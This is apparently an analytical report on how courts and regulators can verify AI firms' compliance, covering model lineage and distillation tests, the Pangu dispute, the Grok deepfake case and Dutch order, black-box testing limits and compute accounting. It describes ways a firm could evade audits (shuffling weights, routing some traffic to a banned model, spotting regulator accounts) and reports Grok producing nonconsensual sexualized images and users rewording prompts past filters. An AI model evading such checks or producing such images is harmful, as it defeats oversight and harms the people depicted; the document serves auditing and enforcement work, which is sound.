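An examiner who has both sets of weights can usually show that a firm made one model by fine-tuning another, with very little risk of a false alarm. Tests that can access the suspect model only through an API have also caught most derived models in trials, but they make more mistakes. Distillation is much harder to detect, because a distilled model contains none of the original's weights.

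Suppose Calder reports deleting its prohibited model. A month later it releases Calder 2, which has the same design and which Calder says it trained from scratch. A neutral examiner holds the sealed copy of the old model and has to find out whether Calder 2 came from it. Comparing file hashes would help only if Calder had left some weights unchanged, so the examiner needs a lineage test, which measures statistical resemblance between the models.

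### Why a copy resembles its parent

Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of units. Training starts from random weights, so chance largely decides which unit ends up responding to, say, French verbs. Two firms that train the same design on the same text will get models that behave alike, but the units that do a given job will be in different positions. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but leaves the units where they are, so unit 900 in a fine-tuned copy still does much the same job as unit 900 in its parent.

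*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this difference. Its starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the two models began from independent random weights. One could measure how much resemblance arises by chance by retraining the old model hundreds of times from new random starts, but that would be far too expensive. The test shuffles the model's units instead. Moving a unit to another position in its layer, together with all its connections, doesn't change the model's output. Because the starting weights were random, each shuffled version was just as likely to come out of training as the real one, a property statisticians call exchangeability.

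If Calder 2 is independent of the old model, it has no reason to resemble the real version more than the shuffled ones. If it is a fine-tuned copy, it should resemble the real version far more, because only there do the units line up. Suppose the examiner makes *T* shuffled copies, and *k* of them resemble Calder 2 at least as closely as the real old model does. Then

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*T* + 1)

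This p-value is the probability that an independent model would do at least this well by luck. The calculation is valid only if the old model's training treated all the units in a layer alike, as common methods do. It doesn't matter how Calder 2 was trained, so the protection against false alarms doesn't rely on Calder's account of the new model.

Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design and detected all 69 related pairs. One of the derived models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B.

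The tests might wrongly link two models that different teams trained in nearly the same way. To check, the researchers trained two models of identical design on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests at each of four points in training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable because 16 independent tests of unrelated models would produce a value that low about a third of the time.

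Calder could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units of Calder 2 before releasing it. This would take little effort and wouldn't affect the product. The researchers therefore designed a second test for models in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights. Calder would have to shuffle both sets in the same way, or the model would stop working properly. The examiner matches the units of the two models using one set, matches them again using the other, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings will agree regardless of how Calder shuffled the units.

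This second test has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread out as valid p-values would be. Related pairs scored almost zero, even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. The test also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Tracing parts of a model this way would be useful if Calder had kept only the most valuable part of its old model.

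Newer tools need few resources for such checks. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full file is about 15 gigabytes, and compares this sample with a database of well-known models. In a test of 15 models with documented parents against eight candidates, the tool found the correct parent in all 13 cases where that parent was among the candidates, and raised no false alarm on the other 107 pairs. This is a good result, but the trial was small. A tool that wrongly flagged nearly 3 percent of unrelated pairs would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 107 of them.

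The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merged model, which a developer makes by blending the weights of several others. In one test, its estimates were within about one percentage point of the published proportions. This would matter if a court's order covered anything made "in whole or in part" from a prohibited model, because Calder could have blended the old model into a lawful one.

Other methods rely on features that are harder to disguise. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses singular values, which describe how strongly a grid of weights stretches its inputs. Shuffling the units doesn't change these values. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal signals associated with refusing a request, and reports high accuracy in identifying 76 derivative models. Heavy alteration weakens some weight-based tests, though. In *From Representations to Computational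 Trajectories* (2026), extensive fine-tuning lowered two older measures, but a newer one stayed close to its maximum on the same models.

### What a p-value of one in a thousand proves

Suppose the examiner makes 999 shuffled copies of Calder's old model and scores how closely the original and each copy resemble Calder 2, on a scale where 1 means identical. The original scores 0.97, and the best shuffled copy scores 0.02. No copy scores as high as the original, so *k* is zero and the p-value is 1 in 1,000. If Calder 2 were independent of the old model, each of the 1,000 versions would be equally likely to score highest, so the original would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so.

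The p-value would have been the same if the real model had scored 0.021, so the examiner should report the scores as well. The number of copies also limits how small the p-value can be. With 999,999 copies, it could fall to one in a million. Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit by matching the units directly and calculating how likely such a match would be by chance. For related models, that probability was often too small for a computer's ordinary arithmetic to represent.

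The probability that Calder copied its old model depends partly on how plausible the accusation was before the test. The p-value alone therefore doesn't establish a 99.9 percent chance of copying, though it could easily be misread that way in court. Suppose a former engineer had reported the copying, and the judge thought it as likely as not. If the test always detects real copies, the result multiplies the odds by a thousand, from even to 1,000 to 1.

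Now suppose that a regulator has no particular suspect and tests 5,000 public models, of which five descend from Calder's. The test flags those five and, by chance, about five of the 4,995 unrelated models. A flagged model is then as likely to be unrelated as to be descended from Calder's. The first result is therefore not proof, but the regulator can fix this by testing the ten flagged models again with a million shuffles each.

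The controls also have to be exchangeable. An accuser might instead compare Calder 2 with the old model and with 999 models from other companies, and find that the old model ranked first. That could happen simply because both of Calder's models learned a lot about elevators and the others didn't. The formula would still give one in a thousand, but that result would be very weak evidence of descent.

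Even a valid and tiny p-value only rules out independent starting weights. There are several ways in which two models can share a start:

- Calder fine-tuned the prohibited model and renamed it.
- Both models descend from a third one. If Calder had built its old model on an open-weight model, every other firm that used the same base would match too.
- Calder went back to a checkpoint from early in the old model's training and continued from there with different data.

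In the last case, whether Calder has breached the order may depend on what the order covers. If it covers the elevator manuals, and Calder saved the checkpoint before training on any of them, Calder 2 may contain nothing from them. If it covers the old model and all its checkpoints, Calder is in breach. The test result would be the same either way, so the examiner would need dated training records to tell the two cases apart.

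The p-value also doesn't identify which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) proposes a way to identify the root of a family of related models, but if a court had one model in sealed storage before the other existed, the dates are better evidence. If the innocent explanations have been ruled out, a strong match on the weights should easily meet the "clear and convincing" standard for contempt. A weak match shouldn't clear Calder, which may have disguised the copy or distilled the old model instead.

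### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

The most prominent public dispute over a model's origin was about how to interpret a resemblance. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which argued that Huawei had built its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated how widely the weights varied in each layer's attention matrices, which help a model relate the words of a text to one another. This gave each model a curve from its first layer to its last. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, while correlations for unrelated pairs of models typically fell between about 0.3 and 0.7.

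The group found similar patterns in another part of the network, the feed-forward layers. Huawei's technical documentation described training on 13 trillion tokens. HonestAGI answered that even that much additional training had not erased what Pangu inherited from Qwen.

Huawei denied that Pangu was derived from Qwen. The group's analysis then disappeared from its public repository, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the numbers while the international press covered the dispute. They also write that people argued for days about the 0.927 figure before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models.

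The correlation was high enough to justify an investigation, but it is much weaker evidence than an exact test on the weights. A curve reduces each layer's millions of weights to one number, and two firms that use similar training settings might get similar curves without any copying. The range for unrelated pairs shows that 0.927 was unusual, but not how often an unrelated pair would reach it. For the feed-forward layers, the paper compared only two Qwen models, which is too few to establish how much independent models normally differ.

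The two models also have different architectures, which makes it harder to match up their units. Pangu is a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of its parts for every piece. The public record contains a suspicious resemblance and Huawei's denial. Huawei could have answered the accusation more convincingly by giving a neutral examiner its starting weights and earliest checkpoints to verify.

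### Tests that need only an API

An examiner often can't get the suspect model's weights, especially if the model belongs to a company that isn't party to the case. Comparing raw outputs is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, which Meta derived from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did. A useful test has to establish how much agreement to expect from unrelated models.

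*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares a suspect model with its possible parent and with control models. The examiner gives them all the same short, random prompts, chosen so that the next word isn't obvious, and counts how often the possible parent and each control choose the same next token as the suspect. If the possible parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does, the test flags the suspect as derived from it.

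Suppose Calder 2 agrees with the old model on 1,380 of 3,000 prompts, or 46 percent, and with the closest control on 1,200, or 40 percent. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise less than once in 500,000 tests. But a small p-value means only that Calder 2 resembles the old model more than it resembles the controls. The controls, unlike the shuffled copies, are different models, so training data that Calder 2 shares with the old model could explain the gap.

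Across more than 600 models, the test detected 80 to 90 percent of the derived ones, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct. Using more prompts made the test more sensitive but also produced more false positives, because the test then picked up fainter similarities, some of which don't come from descent. In the more varied of the two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts per model raised the share of derived models detected from 56 to 77 percent but lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 95 to 92 percent. Positive results were almost always correct when the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, which is the usual situation in a lawsuit.

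Poor controls do much more damage. With only four controls picked at random from the varied collection, fewer than one in ten accusations was correct. A general chatbot is a bad control for a model trained for elevator repair, because almost any two elevator models will agree more with each other than with the chatbot. If several models could be the parent, the method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether one of them is significantly closer to the suspect than the rest.

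Later trials of the same test gave very different results. *Witness Overlap* reports that, on 176 models, the test detected 146 of 160 related pairs and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated ones. But Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, found that it detected only 19.4 percent of related pairs when they allowed false alarms on 1 percent of unrelated ones. Prompt format probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues queried many suspects through a chat template, which wraps each question in extra text, but gave some of the original models plain text. When they used plain text throughout, the test separated related from unrelated pairs slightly better overall than their own method did.

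Their own method, Stemma, works better after such changes because it compares answers to multiple-choice questions. It selects 40 questions that the original model consistently gets wrong, preferring mistakes that an unrelated model doesn't make. Shared mistakes of this kind suggest a common origin, as they do when two programs contain the same pointless error. The examiner asks the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders, making 160 queries in total. In one illustration, a related model gave the same answers as the original to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model to 10.

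Stemma detected 87.8 percent of related pairs in a trial with 770 pairs, again with false alarms on 1 percent of unrelated ones. In a second trial, which varied the instructions and settings around the models, it detected 93.5 percent. These results apply when nobody is trying to evade the test. The questions came from a public collection, so Calder could retrain its model to answer them differently. A private set of questions would make this harder. Zhang and colleagues warn that their scores should not be the sole basis for enforcement. That seems right, since a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag 50 of 5,000 unrelated models.

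### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test, which gives exact p-values without access to the suspect model's weights. It relies on a model predicting text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so how well an independent model predicts each example should not depend on the order in which the old model saw them. If Calder 2 predicts the old model's later training examples better than the earlier ones, it probably descends from the old model.

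The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. Suppose the examiner tests 78,000 passages of 64 tokens, about 5 million tokens in all, and finds a correlation of 0.02. That is 5.6 standard deviations from zero (0.02 times the square root of 78,000). An unrelated model would produce a correlation at least this large about once in 100 million tests.

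Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. They used 100,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 5 million for the OLMo models. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the changes that obscured their origin also reduced their quality considerably. The test works best when the API returns the probability of each token, but the researchers could also estimate the probabilities from the model's answers.

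The examiner needs to know the order of the original training data, and only Calder has a record of it. If Calder supplied a false order, the test would miss the connection. To guard against this, the examiner can first run the test on the sealed copy of the old model, which should show a clear correlation if the order is genuine. Kuditipudi and colleagues accidentally demonstrated such a check when they found strong evidence that a widely used research model had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one stated in its documentation.

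They also tried to identify a model from published text alone. The examiner repeats the last part of the original training several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than it fits the retrained versions. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was about 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. In experiments with very small models, modest fine-tuning weakened the test. The test might support a case based on a suspect's published articles, but the evidence would be weak.

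The table compares the main tests.

| Test | Access to the suspect | Size of the trial | Derived models detected | False alarms | Queries to the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 210 pairs | All 69 related pairs | The examiner sets the rate | None |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Part of the weights | 120 pairs | All 13 related pairs | None in 107 unrelated pairs | None |
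| Kuditipudi and colleagues | API | More than 40 derived models | All but six at *p* ≤ 10⁻⁸ | The examiner sets the rate | 100,000 to 5 million tokens |
| Nikolić and colleagues | API | More than 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of accusations | 3,000 prompts, or 500 selected ones |
| Zhang and colleagues | API | 770 pairs | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs | 160 questions |

### When no weights are copied

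Calder could also train Calder 2 from random weights on its old model's answers. The test by Zhu and colleagues would classify the two models as independent, which is correct under the test's own definition. Bin Adil and Aamir likewise say that no analysis of the weights can detect distillation. Verifying compliance with an order that covers distilled models therefore requires evidence from the models' behavior or from records.

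One approach is to train some models on another model's outputs and some without them, then see which group the suspect resembles. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, distilled some small models from a teacher by training them on its written reasoning, and trained others only on reference answers to the same kind of problem. They then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning and used the results as a baseline for judging suspects. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which means it would also wrongly flag about one in 50 models that weren't distilled from the teacher.

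This was a preliminary study with a single teacher, and every suspect had the same 3-billion-parameter design. An examiner who calculated the p-value by ranking, as in the earlier example, would need at least 49 innocent comparison models to reach 0.02. Training that many is affordable for small models but not for models the size of Calder's. The examiner would also have to guess how Calder had trained its model, and a poor guess could make the comparison misleading.

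A developer that expects others to distill its model can prepare evidence by watermarking the outputs. The model slightly favors certain tokens according to a secret key, and a student trained on those outputs picks up the same preference. Anyone with the key can later test for it. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) choose the tokens that should leave the clearest trace in a student. On math, dialogue and programming tasks, this made distillation easier to detect than earlier methods did, even when the researchers didn't know the student's design, with little loss in the quality of the answers.

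*Watermark Basins* (2026) measured detection rates on 1,200 distilled models, with 24 different designs, for each version of the watermark. With one version, the new test detected 45 percent of the distilled models at a p-value of 0.001 or lower, compared with 1.3 percent for an existing method. In a separate comparison of teachers, it detected 96 to 100 percent at the looser threshold of 0.05. A regulator could use the looser threshold to decide whom to investigate, but it would flag one innocent model in 20.

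A court can't watermark answers that Calder has already collected. Watermarks are more useful for a lasting ban on distilling a competitor's model, because the competitor can start marking its outputs on the day of the order. But a detected watermark wouldn't prove that Calder broke the ban deliberately, since marked answers could have entered its training data through ordinary web data.

Traits can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a teacher model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on only those numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favorite animal. This effect, called subliminal learning, suggests that Calder could delete every answer that mentioned the old model's traits and still pass those traits to a new model.

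Subliminal learning would make a poor test for distillation, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on using the same background instructions in training and testing. One student that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned them in about 50 percent of its answers when given its training instructions. Without those instructions, the rate was only 13 percent, not much higher than the 9 percent before training. A student that doesn't show the trait could therefore easily have been trained on the teacher's outputs.

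Sometimes the best evidence of distillation is an admission. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that on April 30, 2026, Musk testified in *Musk v. Altman*, his lawsuit against OpenAI, that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. An admission under questioning by opposing lawyers is stronger evidence of distillation than a p-value of 0.02. But "to some extent" could mean a brief experiment or a large part of a model's training, and none of these tests can measure how much of a model's ability came from its teacher.

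Records can be more specific about the amount. For example, a supplier's logs could show how many answers an account received. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that major AI providers have deployed systems to detect distillation. But if Calder distills its own old model on its own machines, no supplier has a log of the requests, so the examiner has to find evidence that the old model was still running.

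## What can testing the product from outside show?

Anyone with an account can test whether a product still gives a forbidden answer, and one such answer may be enough to prove that a firm is breaking an output ban. Tests that find no forbidden answers are much weaker evidence that the firm is complying. They put an upper limit on how often the product could be failing, but that limit can be surprisingly high, and it applies only to the version the testers could reach. The best-documented example is the 2026 dispute over sexualized images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

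### What xAI restricted in January

In late December 2025, xAI made it easy for users of X to edit posted photos with Grok, and many used Grok to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, sampled 20,000 of the images that Grok produced and posted to X over 11 days, and judged 65 percent to be sexualized. The group applied this share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images, which gave about 3 million sexualized images (PPC Land, 2026). It estimated that some 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

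xAI says it added filters against sexualized images of minors on January 4. On January 9 it limited image generation to paying subscribers, who are in theory easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, replied that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. On January 14 X announced that it had stopped the public @grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and xAI says it tightened the safeguards again on January 20.

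The nonprofit AI Forensics sampled Grok's public images and found people in minimal clothing in over half of those from around the new year, but in only about 10 percent by January 13 and 14, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Most of that drop therefore came before X's announcement.

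### The Reuters tests

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested both the chatbot and the public account. They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked Grok to turn them into sexualized or humiliating images, often saying that the person shown had not consented. The public account had largely stopped producing such images, but the chatbot had not. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28.

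The share of requests that Grok fulfilled fell from 82 to 67 percent between rounds. The tests are strong evidence that xAI's later measures did not reliably stop Grok from fulfilling these requests, but only weak evidence that the measures helped, because a difference that large would arise about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. It was also hard to tell why a request went unfulfilled. Only seven of the 24 unfulfilled requests drew a reply that described the request as inappropriate. Others got no reply, a generic error, or a picture of someone else.

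The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all declined. This makes it harder to argue that chatbots couldn't have recognized the requests. But Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its results don't show how often Grok would have broken a law that covers only those.

### The test that persuaded a Dutch judge

Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, took xAI and two X companies to court in Amsterdam. On March 6 the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children. Offlimits met the lawyers on March 9 and afterwards gave Grok a photo of a real man. Grok produced a sexualized video of him without checking whether he had consented.

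According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the companies argued that they shared Offlimits' aims, that the January safeguards worked, and that any forbidden images were the work of users, for whom Grok was only a tool. They had also repeated Offlimits' prompts and found that the version of Grok built into X refused them.

The judge was not convinced. The companies claimed that Grok could not produce sexual images of children, but also that no safeguard could be guaranteed to work every time. They admitted that they had not tested prompts mentioning underage ages, because doing so is illegal. It was also unclear why the January measures covered Grok on X and on its website, but apparently not the standalone app. The judge held that xAI is the right party to prevent the images because it controls what Grok can do, whether or not users are also liable.

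On March 26 the court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress residents of the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also banned making or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands, and barred the X companies from offering Grok on X while it was in breach. Each of the three companies must confirm in writing that it has complied and explain how. A company that disobeys owes €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million.

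One video was enough partly because Offlimits was requesting urgent, provisional measures and needed only to raise reasonable doubt. The judge held that it had done so, and that the companies had not done enough to show that their safeguards worked. Reasonable doubt would not be enough in an American contempt case. The lawyers' categorical denial also helped Offlimits, because a single counterexample contradicted it. The same video would have been much less damaging to a claim that Grok refused 99 percent of such requests.

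Offlimits needed no permission, source code, expert examiner or court-ordered access to make the video. It produced the evidence in a day, three days before the hearing. Motorola, by comparison, took more than two years to learn enough about Hytera's redesigned radios to ask for contempt proceedings.

### Why a failed repeat proves little

xAI's repeat of the prompts didn't settle whether the video could still be made. Offlimits said that it had used free and paid Grok accounts, while the refusals that xAI reported came from Grok on X. xAI might also have blocked the prompts by then. Chance matters too, because a model can respond differently to the same request. If a prompt succeeds one time in five, ten attempts in a row will all fail about 11 percent of the time.

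The companies reasonably complained that they had asked Offlimits for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results, but didn't receive examples until the day before the hearing. Without those details, a firm can't investigate a failure, and a court can't easily rule out a fake. But if a tester discloses every prompt, the firm can easily block only those prompts. A sensible compromise is to disclose half of them and keep the rest for a second round of testing. If the product then refuses the disclosed prompts but still answers the others, the firm has probably blocked only the prompts it was shown.

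### What happened after the order

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of an appeal or of a ruling that any of the companies owes the penalty, although either could have been missed. As with contempt findings, the absence of a penalty ruling is weak evidence of compliance. A forbidden image made on a Monday is evidence only about that day, so to collect the penalty for the whole week, Offlimits might have to test every day or persuade a court that nothing had changed between tests.

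Later evidence suggests, but doesn't show, a breach of the Dutch order. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported a WIRED investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Instructions for getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. But the images could have predated the restrictions, and the Dutch ban on undressing people covers only residents of the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban has worldwide effect because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives, so it can't apply the ban to Dutch residents alone.

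Canada's privacy commissioner reached a similar view of the safeguards without relying on a single test. The commissioner asked the companies to suspend the tool until they had fixed it, but they refused, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. On June 11 the commissioner found that the companies had added layers of safeguards but had not shown that these worked, and left the complaint unresolved. The companies promised regular reports to show that the safeguards work.

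Barmann (2026) reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that Virginia and Oregon sued over the images in November. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026, and it was still pending on December 3. That day, Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

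### What a clean set of tests proves

If a tester sends 300 requests and finds no violations, the true violation rate could be zero or just too low for 300 tests to detect. If the rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the tests can't rule out at 95 percent confidence, roughly 3/*n*. For 300 tests, that is about 1 percent. A product that handles a million requests a day could therefore produce 10,000 violations a day and still have about a 5 percent chance of passing.

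| Clean tests | Highest rate not ruled out | Violations per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These figures assume that the tests are a representative sample of what users ask. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so testing a random sample wastes nearly all the effort. Suppose one request in a thousand seeks a forbidden image, or 1,000 of the million each day. If a tester sends 300 typical requests of that kind and the product refuses them all, at most about 1 percent of the 1,000 get through, or ten a day. Reaching the same limit with a random sample of all requests would take about 300,000 tests. But the tester needs a good estimate of how many forbidden requests users send, and usually only the firm has the logs.

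Repetition can make a test look larger than it is. If the 300 requests consist of 30 ideas, each worded in ten ways that the filter treats identically, the tester has run only 30 independent tests, and the limit is then 9.5 percent.

The bigger problem is that people who want forbidden images choose their words to get past the safeguards. xAI and X told the Canadian commissioner that users had succeeded by replacing explicit terms with innocent-sounding ones. Once someone finds a wording that works and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it. Finding no violations in last week's typical requests would therefore be weak evidence that there will be few next week. Testers can look for such wordings themselves, but then they are measuring how hard the product is to break, and the 3/*n* rule no longer gives the violation rate.

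The most serious part of the order, which covers sexual images of children, is also the hardest to check from outside. The most direct test is to try to generate such images, and in many places nobody can lawfully do that. Offlimits submitted pictures of a fictional young person of uncertain age, and the judge did not decide whether the pictures were illegal.

Even rare violations would break an absolute ban. A product with a million requests a day and a violation rate of one in a million would break it on about 63 percent of days. This partly supports the companies' point that no safeguard is perfect, but that point is hard to square with their claim that the images were impossible to produce. The judge observed that if that claim was true, the companies would owe nothing.

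### Versions that testers can't reach

"Grok" is the name of several products, so passing a test on one is weak evidence about the others. The table follows the Canadian commissioner's description of the different versions, except for the last row, which applies to any developer.

| Version | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| @grok account on X | Its public replies, and its answers to the tester's requests | Replies deleted before anyone saved them |
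| Chatbot inside X | Its answers to the tester's requests | What other users receive, unless they share a link |
| Grok app and website | Its answers to the tester's requests | What other users receive, unless they share a link |
| API for developers | Its answers to a tester who pays for access | What other companies' products do with it |
| Copies inside the company | Nothing | All use |

The nonprofits could estimate the number of sexualized images only because Grok had posted them publicly. xAI told the commissioner that even it had no reliable way to count the harmful images on the app and website. Moving forbidden use from the public account to the app would therefore lower the public count even if the total stayed the same.

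Test results can also depend on the tester's location. X said in January that it would apply further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", without naming them, so a filter might block a tester in London but not a user in another country. For an order like the Dutch one, which protects people based on where they live, testers would need to send requests from several countries using photos of consenting Dutch volunteers. The volunteers' consent wouldn't affect the results as long as the product doesn't check for it.

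A firm can also apply different restrictions to different customers. Suppose a court bans Calder's product from giving elevator repair instructions, and Calder adds a filter to the public version. Without retraining the model, Calder could switch the filter off for its own staff or for one large customer under a private contract, and no public test would detect it. Calder might also recognize a regulator's account and apply stricter filters to it, so testers should use ordinary accounts that nobody can connect to them.

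### Which model is the interface serving?

If the order forbids a model instead of an output, a tester has to identify the model behind the interface. Checking whether an API serves exactly the model the firm claims is simpler than determining a model's lineage. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this check as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted reference copy, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

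Single answers are no use for this, since one model can answer the same prompt in many ways. The test instead measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. One simple measure of similarity is the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. The auditor then calculates

similarity within the reference set + similarity within the API set − 2 × similarity between the sets

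If all three similarities are 0.60, the result is zero, as expected from a single model. If the similarity between the sets is only 0.55, the result is 0.10. To check whether chance could explain that, the auditor can mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets, and repeat the calculation many times. If almost none of the random divisions gives a result as high as 0.10, the API is probably serving something else.

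With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate across various alterations to a model was 77.4 percent. In the summer of 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, one or two of 31 faithful services would fail by chance, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. A real difference doesn't prove dishonesty, because a service may compress a model to save money or run it on slightly different software.

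*DiFR* (2025) describes a newer method, the rank-based uniformity test, which takes only one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the reference model. The examiner scores every answer by how highly the reference model ranks its words, then notes where the API's answer falls among the others. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 200 prompts about 20 should land in the lowest tenth. If 45 do, the models almost certainly differ. Because each prompt is sent only once, the audit also looks more like ordinary use and is probably harder for a provider to spot.

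Both methods compare overall patterns of answers. Alternatively, the provider and the examiner can use the same sampling seed, the number that determines a model's random choices of words. The examiner can then check individual answers against what the reference model would have written. This is more precise, but it requires the provider's cooperation and so gives up one of the main advantages of outside testing.

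To check a ban on Calder's old model, it is better for the examiner to compare the API with the replacement that the court has approved than with the sealed copy of the old model. Any difference from the replacement gives the court a reason to ask what Calder is actually serving, and a small alteration to the old model won't help Calder pass. A difference from the sealed copy would show only that the API isn't serving exactly that model, and Calder could produce one by fine-tuning or compressing the old model slightly.

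Even so, Calder could send most requests to the replacement and a few to the old model. If 1 percent go to the old model at random, about three of an examiner's 300 answers will come from it, too few to shift the averages noticeably. The examiner would do better with questions that the old model answers in a recognizably different way from the replacement. With 300 of those, the chance of getting at least one answer from the old model is about 95 percent. But if Calder reserves the old model for a few private customers, requests from other accounts will never reach it.

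## Can anyone show that no hidden copy is still running?

Nobody can show that a firm has kept no copy of a model, because a file on a disconnected drive leaves nothing to detect. Running the model takes chips and electricity, which an outsider can in principle measure, so large-scale use is hard to hide. Small-scale use can fall within the measurement error or take place on chips the outsider doesn't know about.

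### Stored copies and running copies

Calder's old model can sit on a portable drive in a drawer for years, using no power and sending no traffic. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed much of the monitoring described below, but concedes that once someone has trained a forbidden model, its weights can be "copied undetectably". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that datasets and algorithms also take up little physical space, whereas large-scale computing needs thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to find and count.

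To run the model, someone has to load its weights into the memory of working chips. Calder's 140-gigabyte model needs at least two data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The chips draw power while they run, and questions and answers travel over a network. If Calder rents the chips, the supplier bills it. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use, two chips cost about $2,900 a month, which an employee could put on a credit card.

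A ban on use covers only running copies, but an organization can start a stored copy within minutes. A check that finds nothing running on Monday is therefore weak evidence that nothing is running on Tuesday.

### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting checks that the declared work of a set of chips adds up to all the work they could have done. It has four steps:

1. The firm declares every chip it controls, and inspectors visit a random sample to confirm that the chips are where the firm says they are.
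2. Every job leaves a receipt, which records the chips it used, the hours, and hashes of the model, code and data. A training job also needs a training transcript.
3. The verifier picks receipts at random and repeats part of the work on computers that both sides trust.
4. The verifier adds up the chip-hours that the receipts explain and subtracts them from the chip-hours available. The remainder has to be too small for a violation.

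Shavit proposes that the chips produce part of the record. Their firmware, the basic software built into them, would save a copy of the weights in memory at random moments and record its hash. An inspector could later demand a training transcript showing how those weights were produced. If a firm had 1,000 chips, it would take 243 chip inspections a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run the size of GPT-3's, but only seven for a run about thirty times as large.

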